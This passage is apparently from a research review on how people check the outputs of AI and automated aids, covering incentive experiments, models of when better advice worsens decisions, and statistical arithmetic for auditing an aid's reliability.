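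In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had classified the photograph themselves. The third group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a bonus of 6 pence if they had classified the photograph themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

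Without a bonus, people accepted the AI's answer on 50.5 per cent of images, compared with 13.0 per cent with the flat bonus and 19.9 per cent with the targeted one. This is good evidence that much of the reliance without a bonus was a response to how the job paid.

The evidence that the bonuses improved decisions is much weaker. Accuracy was 64.3 per cent without a bonus, 63.2 per cent with the flat bonus and 65.3 per cent with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report that both bonus conditions differed highly significantly from the one without a bonus, but each difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in a group, a difference that small would normally be far from significant, and the very large test statistics suggest that the weighting in the analysis exaggerated the amount of data. On images where people tend to beat the AI, the targeted bonus raised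 accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. The theory predicts this result, but the same doubt applies to it.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They finished an average of 23.6 images in five minutes, compared with 25.4 in the ordinary condition, and reported a higher mental workload. Multiplying images by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without it.

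Some participants also took advantage of the bonuses. In 45.4 per cent of cases with the flat bonus, people chose to classify an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer, compared with 17.3 per cent in the ordinary condition. Much of this may have been honest agreement, since people who classify more images will match the AI more often. But several participants said they had agreed with the AI and taken the extra step only for the money. Sentinel tasks would avoid this problem, because copying the AI's answer on a planted error earns nothing.

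### When better advice makes decisions worse

The effort model shows that a better aid can lead to more errors, and two other models from 2026 help identify when this happens. Both assume that people know how reliable the advice is, and both measure the quality of the result without subtracting the effort behind it, as an employer or a patient who does none of the work would see it.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, treat the aid's contribution as a substitute for the worker's effort. If the aid is fully reliable and the worker's skill does not change, better assistance never lowers output. The worker aims for a level of output worth reaching and lets the aid do part of the work.

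An unreliable aid can lower output if the worker has to decide whether to do the work before finding out whether the aid has succeeded. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to the worker, doing it by hand takes effort equivalent to 0.2, and the aid either does the whole task or contributes nothing. If the aid fails at least 20 per cent of the time, the worker should do all the work, and every task gets done. If it fails 19 per cent of the time, the worker should do nothing, and 19 per cent of tasks go undone. Reducing the failure rate from 20 to 19 per cent therefore raises the worker's payoff from 0.80 to 0.81 but lowers output from 1 to 0.81. Output rises again as the aid improves further, but it returns to 1 only when the aid never fails.

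Aouad and colleagues also consider an aid that becomes more capable when it works but fails as often as before. Let f(x) be the output from a total input x of skill, effort and assistance. The effect of better assistance depends on −f″(x)/f′(x), the rate at which the returns to extra input diminish. Better assistance lowers average output at first if this rate rises with x, as it does when output approaches a firm ceiling, and always raises output if the rate falls with x.

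The loss disappears if the worker can judge each output perfectly before deciding how much effort to make, but some of it remains if that judgement is imperfect. This supports Wharton's advice to prefer AI with recognisable weak spots. A reviewer benefits in the same way from being able to pick out difficult cases. But even a fully reliable aid can reduce output in the long run if it deprives workers of practice. In the model, this happens when skills fade quickly and depend heavily on effort, so it is more likely with a newly learned programming tool than with basic arithmetic.

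Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study people who receive advice and then decide how much more information to gather. They prove that if there are only two possible states of the world, the advice never makes decisions worse on average, whatever the stakes. For example, a doctor deciding whether a patient has a certain disease investigates until confident enough in one answer or the other. Advice changes how confident the doctor is at the start, but not the level of confidence at which it makes sense to stop. If the advice alone takes the doctor past that level, the decision is better still.

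With three possible states, advice can do harm. In one of their examples, 10 per cent of patients have a severe illness and gain 3 from a treatment, 30 per cent are at low risk and gain 1, and 60 per cent have a condition that makes the treatment harmful, at a loss of 3. Without advice, the doctor investigates before deciding, and the average benefit to patients is 0.364. If an AI identifies every severe case perfectly, the doctor treats those patients and sends the rest home without further tests, because finding the low-risk patients among them is no longer worth the effort. The average benefit falls by 17.6 per cent to 0.300, while the doctor's own payoff, which subtracts the cost of investigating, rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

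The low-risk patients are worse off in this example, even though the AI never gives a wrong answer. Before the advice, a single investigation could find both severe and low-risk cases, and the AI has removed the more valuable of these two reasons to investigate. Chen and colleagues show that, whenever harmful advice is possible, quality can first fall as advice becomes more informative, then rise once the advice is good enough to replace the investigation it discourages.

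Advice is less likely to do harm when the task is to sort cases into categories. Under a standard measure of the cost of information, advice cannot lower average quality if all the categories matter equally, or if there are only three. Chen and colleagues found a loss of only about 0.6 per cent with three urgent categories and one routine one. Advice that a case was probably routine drew attention away from the differences between the urgent categories.

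The guarantee for two states does not carry over to the effort model, where an output is either right or wrong and quality still falls, because the two models assign different costs to checking. For Chen and colleagues, the cost of an investigation is the amount of uncertainty it removes, so the same investigation costs less as the person becomes more certain of the answer. In the effort model, finding half the errors costs 0.125 however rare they are. Similarly, a reviewer who has to read a forty-page report needs an afternoon for it whether such reports are wrong one time in ten or one time in a thousand. The guarantee therefore gives little reassurance to people who depend on that reviewer. It is more relevant to a doctor who can order tests one at a time and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

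## Whether people adjust their checking to reliability, cost and stakes

If people ration their checking sensibly, they should check less when an aid becomes more reliable, and more when checks become easier or errors more harmful. Skipping checks should also benefit them, for example by improving their work on another task. Complacency researchers expect attention to drift from an aid that seems to work, whether or not anyone has weighed the effort of checking against the harm from errors. Economists expect people to ration sensibly, but to consider only the effort and harm that they bear themselves.

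| Change | Reasoned allocation | Drifting attention | Costs borne by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid becomes more reliable | Less checking | Less checking | Less checking |
| Checks become easier | More checking | Little change, if people aren't weighing the effort | More checking |
| Errors harm the checker more | More checking | Some increase, if pressure keeps people alert | More checking |
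| Errors harm other people more | More checking, if the checker counts that harm | Little change | No change |
| An aid takes over part of the job | Other work improves or gets easier | No benefit required | Other work improves or gets easier |

All three views predict that people check more reliable aids less, so evidence of this does little to decide between them. The other predictions are better tests.

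### Reliability

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people watch three automated displays at once. The automation on the three displays was 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays, and the share of failures they detected hardly varied with reliability. The researchers concluded that people by default trust or distrust such a system as a whole.

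This apparent failure to adjust would have done little harm. If the displays had equally many events and each unnoticed failure did the same harm per minute, the square-root rule for running processes would give the displays about 47, 33 and 19 per cent of the looks. Dividing the looks equally instead would raise the harm from unnoticed failures by only about 12 per cent. Bagheri and Jamieson scored performance by the share of failures caught, and someone who wanted to catch the same share on each display would divide their looks equally anyway.

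Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As the automation became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well. Foroughi's result may differ because the studies tested different ranges of reliability. Foroughi's best display was still wrong one time in twenty, while Bailey and Scerbo included levels they considered realistic for aircraft.

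Bailey and Scerbo also found that participants monitored less well when the displays were more demanding, and as they gained experience. People could be weighing the effort of checking against its likely benefit, because demanding displays take more effort to check and a long run without failures is evidence of reliability, but drifting attention would explain both findings equally well.

With experience, people can come to check an aid less even when it is poor. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, gave 75 people a tracking task and a monitoring task, with a warning system that was only 70 per cent reliable. Over three sessions, participants' trust in the system's performance rose and they looked less at the display it monitored. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure can help people match their trust to what a system can do. If participants were too suspicious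 at first, it made sense for them to look less, but the decline alone doesn't show whether they stopped at the right level.

*Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) tested automation with the most realistic reliability. In the study, 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was identified by 34 per cent of participants and the false alarm by 67 per cent. In the 2019 experiment, participants similarly failed to detect about two and a half times as many misses as false alarms.

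Participants may have weighed the effort of checking against its benefit, which would explain this difference. An alarm shows the operator where and when to look, so checking it takes one glance. To find a miss, the operator has to keep searching all three feeds without any sign that something is wrong. But an alarm also attracts attention, so a person who had stopped monitoring would still be more likely to catch a false alarm than a miss. With faults this rare, a detection rate of 34 per cent is weak evidence of whether participants looked too seldom.

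### When the machine reports its own uncertainty

A better test varies how likely each output is to be wrong and tells the checker how likely that is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70 per cent of the statements marked 70 per cent were true, and they explained this to participants. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate assessments improved their chance of winning $20.

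People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50 per cent. Their use of web searches and other sources followed a similar pattern. Weighing effort against earnings predicts this pattern. Research could not earn participants anything when the AI was certain. At 50 per cent, relying only on the AI would have made them right half the time, but they were right 62 per cent of the time. Their own knowledge and research therefore added 12 percentage points, worth about 4 cents per statement before counting the lottery.

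The size of the adjustment fits less well. Participants still spent about 60 per cent as long on statements where they had nothing to gain as on those where they did, although that includes time spent reading the statement and entering an answer. They would also have done better by following the AI whenever it put the probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent. In Moray's terms, they were sceptical about the AI's confident answers.

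Agarwal and colleagues attributed nearly all of this to people's overconfidence in their own evidence. Participants gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but overrated their own findings. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. They put effort in roughly the right places but misjudged its value because, in the terms of the checking model, they overestimated their catch rate and underestimated how often they would overrule correct advice.

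The economists warned that better advice can lead to worse decisions by discouraging effort. In this experiment, confident assessments did discourage effort, but they provided more information than was lost through the reduced effort. In a second experiment, participants were significantly more accurate on statements where they saw the AI's assessment. The most accurate policy tested accepted the AI's answer automatically when the AI was confident and sent only uncertain statements to people. This resembles the rule of checking all the difficult cases and none of the easy ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, this policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

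Most AI systems don't give their users calibrated probabilities, so people may have to judge confidence from the wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65 per cent of confidently worded answers. It combined this rate with how often each model was confidently wrong, and estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer at nearly 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who checks less because an answer sounds confident may be reasoning sensibly from a bad estimate of the error rate.

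### The effort of checking

Designers often add explanations to an AI's answers to help people notice errors. Many experiments found that this did not reduce over-reliance, which in this research means agreeing with the AI when it is wrong. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggested that the explanations had often failed to make checking easier. They argued that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of doing a task themselves against those of relying on the AI, and tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

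The difficulty of the maze and the difficulty of the explanation both affected over-reliance. *When Do XAI Methods Work* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on 340 participants, explains the pattern. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes, since people could easily solve those themselves. They reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes, because checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. If solving a maze takes 60 seconds and checking an explanation takes 10, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile falls to a sixth of what it would be without the explanation.

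In an online experiment with 200 people, Butz and co-workers in Munich found the opposite pattern. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when decisions were easy, but the effect disappeared as decisions became harder. This may be because the explanations were feature-based, meaning they identified the information that influenced the AI's answer. Someone who understands the case can then see whether the AI relied on the wrong things, but someone who finds the case difficult still has to work out the answer. If so, both results fit the view that an explanation helps when it makes checking easier, which does not depend on difficulty alone.

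Researchers have also tested this with language models. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people who used AI to complete a task. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Unlike a source, a fluent explanation may make an answer feel complete without giving the reader anything to check it against.

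General warnings had little effect. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not see it. The notice did not identify which diagnoses were doubtful or make any of them easier to check. By contrast, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. This difference is what we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because specific information lets them direct their checks to the outputs most likely to be wrong.

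These studies provide only indirect evidence on whether people check more when checking is easier. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, nearly all of them measured whether people relied on an answer, and few directly measured whether people checked it. A link to a source can reduce reliance on wrong answers by encouraging more people to check, as we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. But it can also reduce reliance by making each check more likely to succeed, even if nobody checks more often.

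Some designs reduce over-reliance by making people do more work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies in which people received suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions even though people had to fill in the missing parts, which suggests that people do not simply avoid effort.

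A defender of the cost account can reply that someone who completes an explanation has already done most of the check. But the design then works by drawing people into the task before they decide whether a check is worthwhile. This fits better with the view in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think*. The paper argues that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI, which designers can interrupt by making people think. Following a general rule can be a good way to save effort, but someone who does so will respond slowly, if at all, when a particular output becomes easier to check.

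### Misjudging the effort that AI saves

People can weigh effort carefully and still decide badly if they misjudge how much effort each option takes. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such judgements in three studies with 2,691 people. The tasks were simple, such as adding two numbers, and all took less than five minutes. People expected an AI chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier versions, people who used AI took about 10 seconds longer than people who worked alone, largely because writing a prompt took time.

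Participants estimated fairly accurately how long a task would take without AI, expecting 99 seconds when it took 93.7. But they greatly underestimated the time needed with AI, expecting 43.3 seconds when it took 86.2. They judged the mental effort of using AI correctly but overestimated the effort of working alone, at 2.66 on a seven-point scale compared with an actual 2.36. They therefore expected AI to reduce effort by 0.90 points, when it reduced it by 0.62.

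These studies measured whether people used AI, not whether they checked it. But checking an answer often means doing some of the task oneself, so if people overestimate that effort, they will skip some worthwhile checks. The error in these studies was only about 13 per cent, which would change the decision only when the benefit of checking was close to the effort required. The much larger error about time could matter more when people choose whether to do a task themselves or give it to an AI and check the result.

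Brief experience with AI did not correct the mistake. People who had just completed two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had worked alone. They were also more likely to believe AI was faster. Yu and colleagues did not test whether months of use would improve these judgements, but the result is a reason not to assume that people soon learn how much time using AI takes.

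### Stakes and accountability

People respond when errors cost them more. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article about the maze experiments, reports that participants were less likely to over-rely on the AI when a correct answer earned more money. The reward went to the person checking, so the result supports both Moray and the economists.

Accountability is a more common way to give checkers a stake in errors that harm others. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made participants in a flight simulation answerable for different parts of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified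 targets in simulated combat with an aid either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability removed the difference.

The results for professional pilots were less clear. In *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance in a flight simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. The researchers found this in a later analysis, so conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Professional standards may also have made most of the pilots feel accountable already, leaving the experimenters little to add.

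The pilots also missed fewer automation failures when the failures were critical to the flight than when they were less important. This is better evidence that people adjust their checking to the stakes than a general effect of accountability would be, because it compares different checks by the same people. Pressure might make someone more alert to everything, but it doesn't explain why they would favour the altitude over a radio frequency. In the SEEV model of attention, the pilots were responding to value. However, nobody could die in the simulator, so they were probably applying priorities learned in training and on real flights. Someone who has learned good priorities can check sensibly without calculating anything, but may have no such priorities for a new kind of aid.

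Telling people to check is a weaker way to raise the stakes, because ignoring the instruction often has no consequences. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs on a flight simulation. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events, but it missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Students told that they could verify the directives followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones, and those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive did not help, and neither did a second crew member. Students whose training described the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed fewer wrong directives, 2.59 on average, but missed just as many events.

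Having a second crew member did not help, which is hard to explain if each person simply calculates whether checking is worthwhile, since the second person should have caught some of the errors. The economists could reply that each member had less reason to check when the other might do it. In a separate experiment in the report, participants who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which supports the idea that responsibility matters.

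In one study, seventy students imagined that a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which of two engines had failed. They knew how reliable each source was and generally followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. The study varied the stakes by placing the nearest airport close or far away, but this made no difference to their choices. The students had no reason to choose differently, because they could not check any further and the more reliable source is the better choice at any distance from an airport.

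### What people did with the attention they saved

If checks take attention from other work, as Moray argued, people who check less should do that work better or find it easier. Skitka tested this with 80 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events they needed to respond to. It missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong directives for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

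Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 without the aid. But they did not follow the target significantly better, and both groups rated the work as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high.

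The missed events are hard to explain as a reasoned decision to save attention. Students without the aid had to look for every event themselves and caught nearly all of the six in question, yet their tracking was not significantly worse, so the extra looks seem to have interfered little with tracking. High trust doesn't explain the missed events either, because students thought the aid announced only about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. That belief should have led them to look more often than the aid's true reliability required.

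A non-significant difference in one experiment does not prove that the looks took no effort. Reading the aid's messages may also have used some of the attention it saved, which would support Bainbridge's point that checking a computer can add to the operator's work. And students taking part for course credit may have valued even a reduction in effort too small to change their effort ratings. These possibilities make the result less decisive, but anyone who defends the students' checking as optimal needs at least one of them to be true.

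The result also counts against Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people neglect the automation because they concentrate on their manual tasks. If the students had done that, they should have followed the target better. A simpler explanation is that they came to treat the aid's message as the signal to act, so they often did nothing when no message came and often obeyed a message without looking at the gauges.

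## How a checker can know that the system is reliable

The case for rare checking assumes that the checker knows how reliable the aid is, but Skitka's students misjudged this. Someone has to estimate the aid's reliability, usually from the same checks that seem pointless when the aid is reliable.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a reviewer checks n outputs and finds no errors. With error rate p and catch rate d, each check turns up an error with probability p × d, so the chance of a clean record is

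(1 − p × d)^n ≈ e^(−n × p × d)

This falls to 5 per cent when n × p × d is about 3. An error rate above

3 / (n × d)

would therefore produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this value the 95 per cent upper limit on p. If d is 0.8, the reviewer needs about 750 clean checks to bring the limit down to 0.5 per cent, the threshold below which a two-minute check stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. A limit of 0.1 per cent takes 3,750.

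At two minutes each, 750 checks take 25 hours, and a reviewer who sees 20 outputs a day needs more than seven working weeks to complete them. Many good aids will also fail the test. An aid that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs is five times better than it needs to be, but it has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one error in 750 checks. After one error, the reviewer needs about 1,190 checks in all to reach the same limit.

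That standard is stricter than the expected-value model requires, because the model uses the average plausible error rate, while the limit is close to the highest. If the reviewer initially treats every value of p as equally likely, the average after n clean checks is about 1 / (n × d), so 250 clean checks bring it down to 0.5 per cent. Good test results from elsewhere could further reduce the number of checks needed, if the tests resemble the reviewer's own work.

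Similar arithmetic applies to systems that run continuously. The Royal Majesty's GPS had worked for three and a half years, but a clean record of that length can't rule out failures as frequent as one every 14 months, even if the officers would have noticed every failure.

The reviewer also has to know d, the chance that a check catches an error when there is one. If d is 0.4, 750 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is at most 1 per cent. If the reviewer looks without taking anything in, as some of the Berlin trainees did, d is close to zero and the record will stay clean however bad the aid is. Planting errors is one way to measure d, but the estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones.

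### Unchecked outputs that seem to go well

Most of what a reviewer sees of a reliable aid is outputs that they accepted unchecked and never heard about again. This experience counts as evidence only to the extent that errors would have come to light. If a share v of uncaught errors eventually surfaces, then n clean checks and m uneventful acceptances give an upper limit of

3 / (n × d + m × v)

If 2 per cent of errors surface, 1,000 uneventful acceptances are worth 25 checks.

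*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a person who supervises a machine's high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor learns whether the machine was right only by deciding to act, so a doctor who sends the patient home without a biopsy may never find out. Some supervisors in this model keep overruling the machine regularly and never discover whether it is better than they are. Others may come to believe that it is better when it isn't. Both failures can happen to a diligent supervisor who concentrates on making the best decision for the case at hand.

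Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model of complacency includes a loop that they compare to "learned carelessness". When a person skips a check and nothing bad happens, they become more inclined to skip the next one. Noticing a failure makes them less inclined to. In terms of the formula, the careless person counts an unchecked output that causes no visible trouble as a clean check. Suppose an aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time and 2 per cent of its errors surface without a check. Someone who accepts 1,000 of its outputs unchecked has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no trouble. If they counted those outputs as checks with a catch rate of 0.8, they would conclude that the error rate was below 0.4 per cent.

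This is a stronger objection to rare checking than inattention is, because even a person who tries to check at the optimal rate will move away from it if skipped checks keep lowering their estimate of p.

### When reliability can change

An aid can also get worse after it has proved reliable, for instance if the supplier replaces the model. The reviewer has to keep auditing a small random share of outputs to notice this, even if no single check is worth the two minutes it takes.

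Suppose the reviewer audits 2 per cent of outputs and the error rate jumps to 10 per cent. The chance that the reviewer catches an error on any given output is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0016, so the first catch comes after 625 outputs on average. By then the reviewer has made only 12 or 13 checks, and the aid has made about 62 errors, nearly all of which have gone through. If the error rate rises to only 1 per cent, the first catch takes 6,250 outputs on average, and the aid again makes about 62 errors. The average number of errors up to the first catch is 1 / (s × d), where s is the share audited and d is the chance that a check catches an error, so it doesn't depend on the new error rate.

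The best size for the audit depends on how often such jumps occur. On the 99.9 per cent reliable aid, an audit check takes 2 minutes and prevents an average loss of 0.4, so auditing wastes 1.6 × s minutes per output. After a jump to 10 per cent, an unaudited output costs 38 minutes more than it would if the reviewer knew about the jump and checked everything. If a jump occurs once in N outputs, and the reviewer learns of it only through the audit, the total is lowest at about

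s = √(297 / N)

The reviewer should audit 2 per cent of outputs if the aid's error rate jumps about once in 740,000 outputs, about 5 per cent if it jumps once in 100,000, and about 17 per cent if it jumps once in 10,000. These figures use the earlier square-root rule for running processes, treating a hidden rise in the error rate as the unnoticed failure.

One caught error does not prove that the aid has changed, since a 2 per cent audit of an unchanged aid would still catch about one error every 62,500 outputs. The reviewer can quickly find out by checking the next 50 outputs. If the aid were now wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance of finding no errors among them would be less than 2 per cent.

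The audited outputs have to be a random sample. Checking only the outputs that look odd will probably catch more errors, but it gives no information about errors in outputs that look normal.

Auditing may also keep the reviewer in practice. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) predicts that people may learn less about judging for themselves from an assistant that is always right than from one known to err, because they check it less. In the theory, people learn as much from a genuine check whatever prompted it, so an audit check should help the reviewer's skill as much as one prompted by suspicion. The paper proposes a way to test this.

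### Errors that cluster

An aid can be highly reliable on average and still be bad at one kind of case. Suppose one output in 200 concerns patients who take a particular drug, and the aid is wrong about 20 per cent of them but never about anyone else. It is 99.9 per cent reliable overall. A random sample of 750 outputs will contain only about four of these patients, too few to show how often the aid is wrong about them. To collect 750 of them by random sampling, the reviewer would have to audit about 150,000 outputs.

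A reviewer who suspects the drug can check every patient who takes it. The danger is a kind of case that nobody has thought to check separately. A shift in the mix of cases can also raise the aid's error rate. If one patient in ten starts taking the drug, the rate rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent, although the aid has not changed.

People can learn where an aid tends to fail. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Bansal and co-workers on "error boundaries", the combinations of features that mark the cases an aid gets wrong. How well people worked with the aid depended on how simple the boundary was and whether the aid failed always or only sometimes inside it.

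Errors may also cluster in the cases that people find hardest. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on steering ships past each other, the researchers programmed their aid to err more often on difficult problems because they considered this highly plausible for real automation. If real aids do err this way, reviewers catch the smallest share of errors where the aid is wrong most often. A reviewer might catch 80 per cent of ordinary mistakes but only 30 per cent of those the aid actually makes. Then 750 clean checks would support an upper limit of 1.3 per cent on the error rate, rather than 0.5 per cent.

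A clean record is even weaker evidence when errors share a cause. For example, a bad data feed might spoil a whole day's outputs. If a reviewer makes 150 checks a day for five days and finds no errors, those 750 checks cover only five days, too few to rule out that 45 per cent of days are bad. Spreading the same checks over a year would give much better evidence.

On the other hand, an audit is more useful when errors share a cause. If one fault makes all 100 of a day's outputs wrong, a 2 per cent audit has an 80 per cent chance of catching at least one, and the reviewer can then recall the rest. If the 100 errors were unrelated, the same audit would catch one or two and miss the others.

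### Failures that a typical user never meets

In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens uses "black swan" for a failure so rare that users don't expect it to happen, at least to them. Wickens illustrates this with a failure that has a frequency of 0.1 per cent across the population and that the typical user never experiences.

If such a failure affects one user in 1,000 over a career, the other 999 will retire with a perfect record and what seems like good reason to believe the failure doesn't happen. They can't correct this belief by paying closer attention to their own experience. It would take about 3,000 clean careers to show that the failure affects fewer than one user in 1,000, so the evidence has to come from pooled records such as a manufacturer's fault reports or a regulator's incident files. Pooling also helps with more common errors. Ten reviewers who use the same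 aid on similar work and share their results need only 75 clean checks each to reach the 0.5 per cent limit.

### How people learn from failures

People often respond worst to the first failure they experience, and it can change how they treat the aid afterwards. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the Berlin experiments, where trainees who had seen the aid miss a fault were far more likely to notice the next one. Wickens recommends arranging a failure during training so that people don't experience their first one on the job, and argues that people learn more robustly from experience than from a description.

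Other evidence is less encouraging. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with advice from an automated assistant. The assistant's reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent over six blocks of 50 images for one group, and rose from 50 to 100 per cent for the other. Participants saw the correct answer after every image. Those who began with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, but neither group's trust changed significantly as reliability changed, even though the first group must have seen the assistant start to fail in the second block. Trust did not change significantly either in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an earlier experiment with rising and falling reliability.

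Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, which Holland and Neyedli took as a sign of complacency. But the images were almost evenly split between the two colours, so following the assistant may have been the best option for much of the experiment. Wickens also points out that trust often correlates only weakly with how much people depend on a machine.

Strickland and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid, saw the correct answer each time, and then estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next ship. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. The students' estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it, and they depended heavily on the most recent result.

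The model that fitted best overall assumes that a person keeps two running estimates, one slow and one fast. After each output, both change according to

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

where the result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The person normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. In one condition, the average values were 0.03 for the slow α, 0.35 for the fast one and 0.30 for the threshold. Someone with these values who began with complete confidence in the aid would lower their estimate to 65 per cent after a single error, then raise it to 97 per cent after the next correct answer. That would be a dramatic first-failure effect, but a very short one.

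Such a person also has too short a memory to judge a highly reliable aid. The slow estimate depends mainly on the last few dozen results, so it is close to 100 per cent nearly all the time whether the aid is wrong once in 1,000 outputs or once in 10,000. A person with a longer memory is slower to notice a change in reliability. If someone who gives every result equal weight sees 1,000 correct outputs and then ten errors in the next 100, they will put the error rate at about 0.9 per cent, although it is now 10 per cent. The experiments used aids that were at most 95 per cent reliable over a phase, so nobody has shown that people learn about much better aids in the same way.

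Trust seems to recover more slowly than this model suggests. The Berlin trainees' trust was slow to return after an early failure, and *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* summarises a wider finding that people lose trust quickly, rebuild it with difficulty and eventually settle on a stable level. Giving failures more weight than successes can be reasonable. After 750 clean checks, one more success hardly changes the upper limit on the error rate, but one error raises it from 0.5 to about 0.8 per cent.

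### Mistaken beliefs about what AI finds hard

People also judge an aid by what they know about other people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to human volunteers. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right and the volunteers 67 per cent, and the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. But when 911 other people predicted its answers, they expected it to do worse on the problems that are hard for humans. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

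A reviewer who thinks this way will check the outputs that a person would have found difficult to produce. If the aid's errors are unrelated to what people find difficult, those checks will catch no more errors than random checks would, and they will probably take longer.

Experience only partly corrected the mistake. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI. Humans were right on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. At the end, 55 per cent of participants chose that policy when the AI had a name and a human manner, compared with 73 per cent when the researchers presented it as a black box. Another 34 per cent gave the human-like AI every problem, while 15 per cent did so with the black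 box. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, so its pattern of errors matters less than the finding about what people expect.

People may also infer too much or too little from a first failure, depending on how human it seems. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a highly accurate parenting chatbot. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger. The stranger answers reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80 per cent more than the humanlike ones did, and fewer people then chose a link to it (39 per cent rather than 49).

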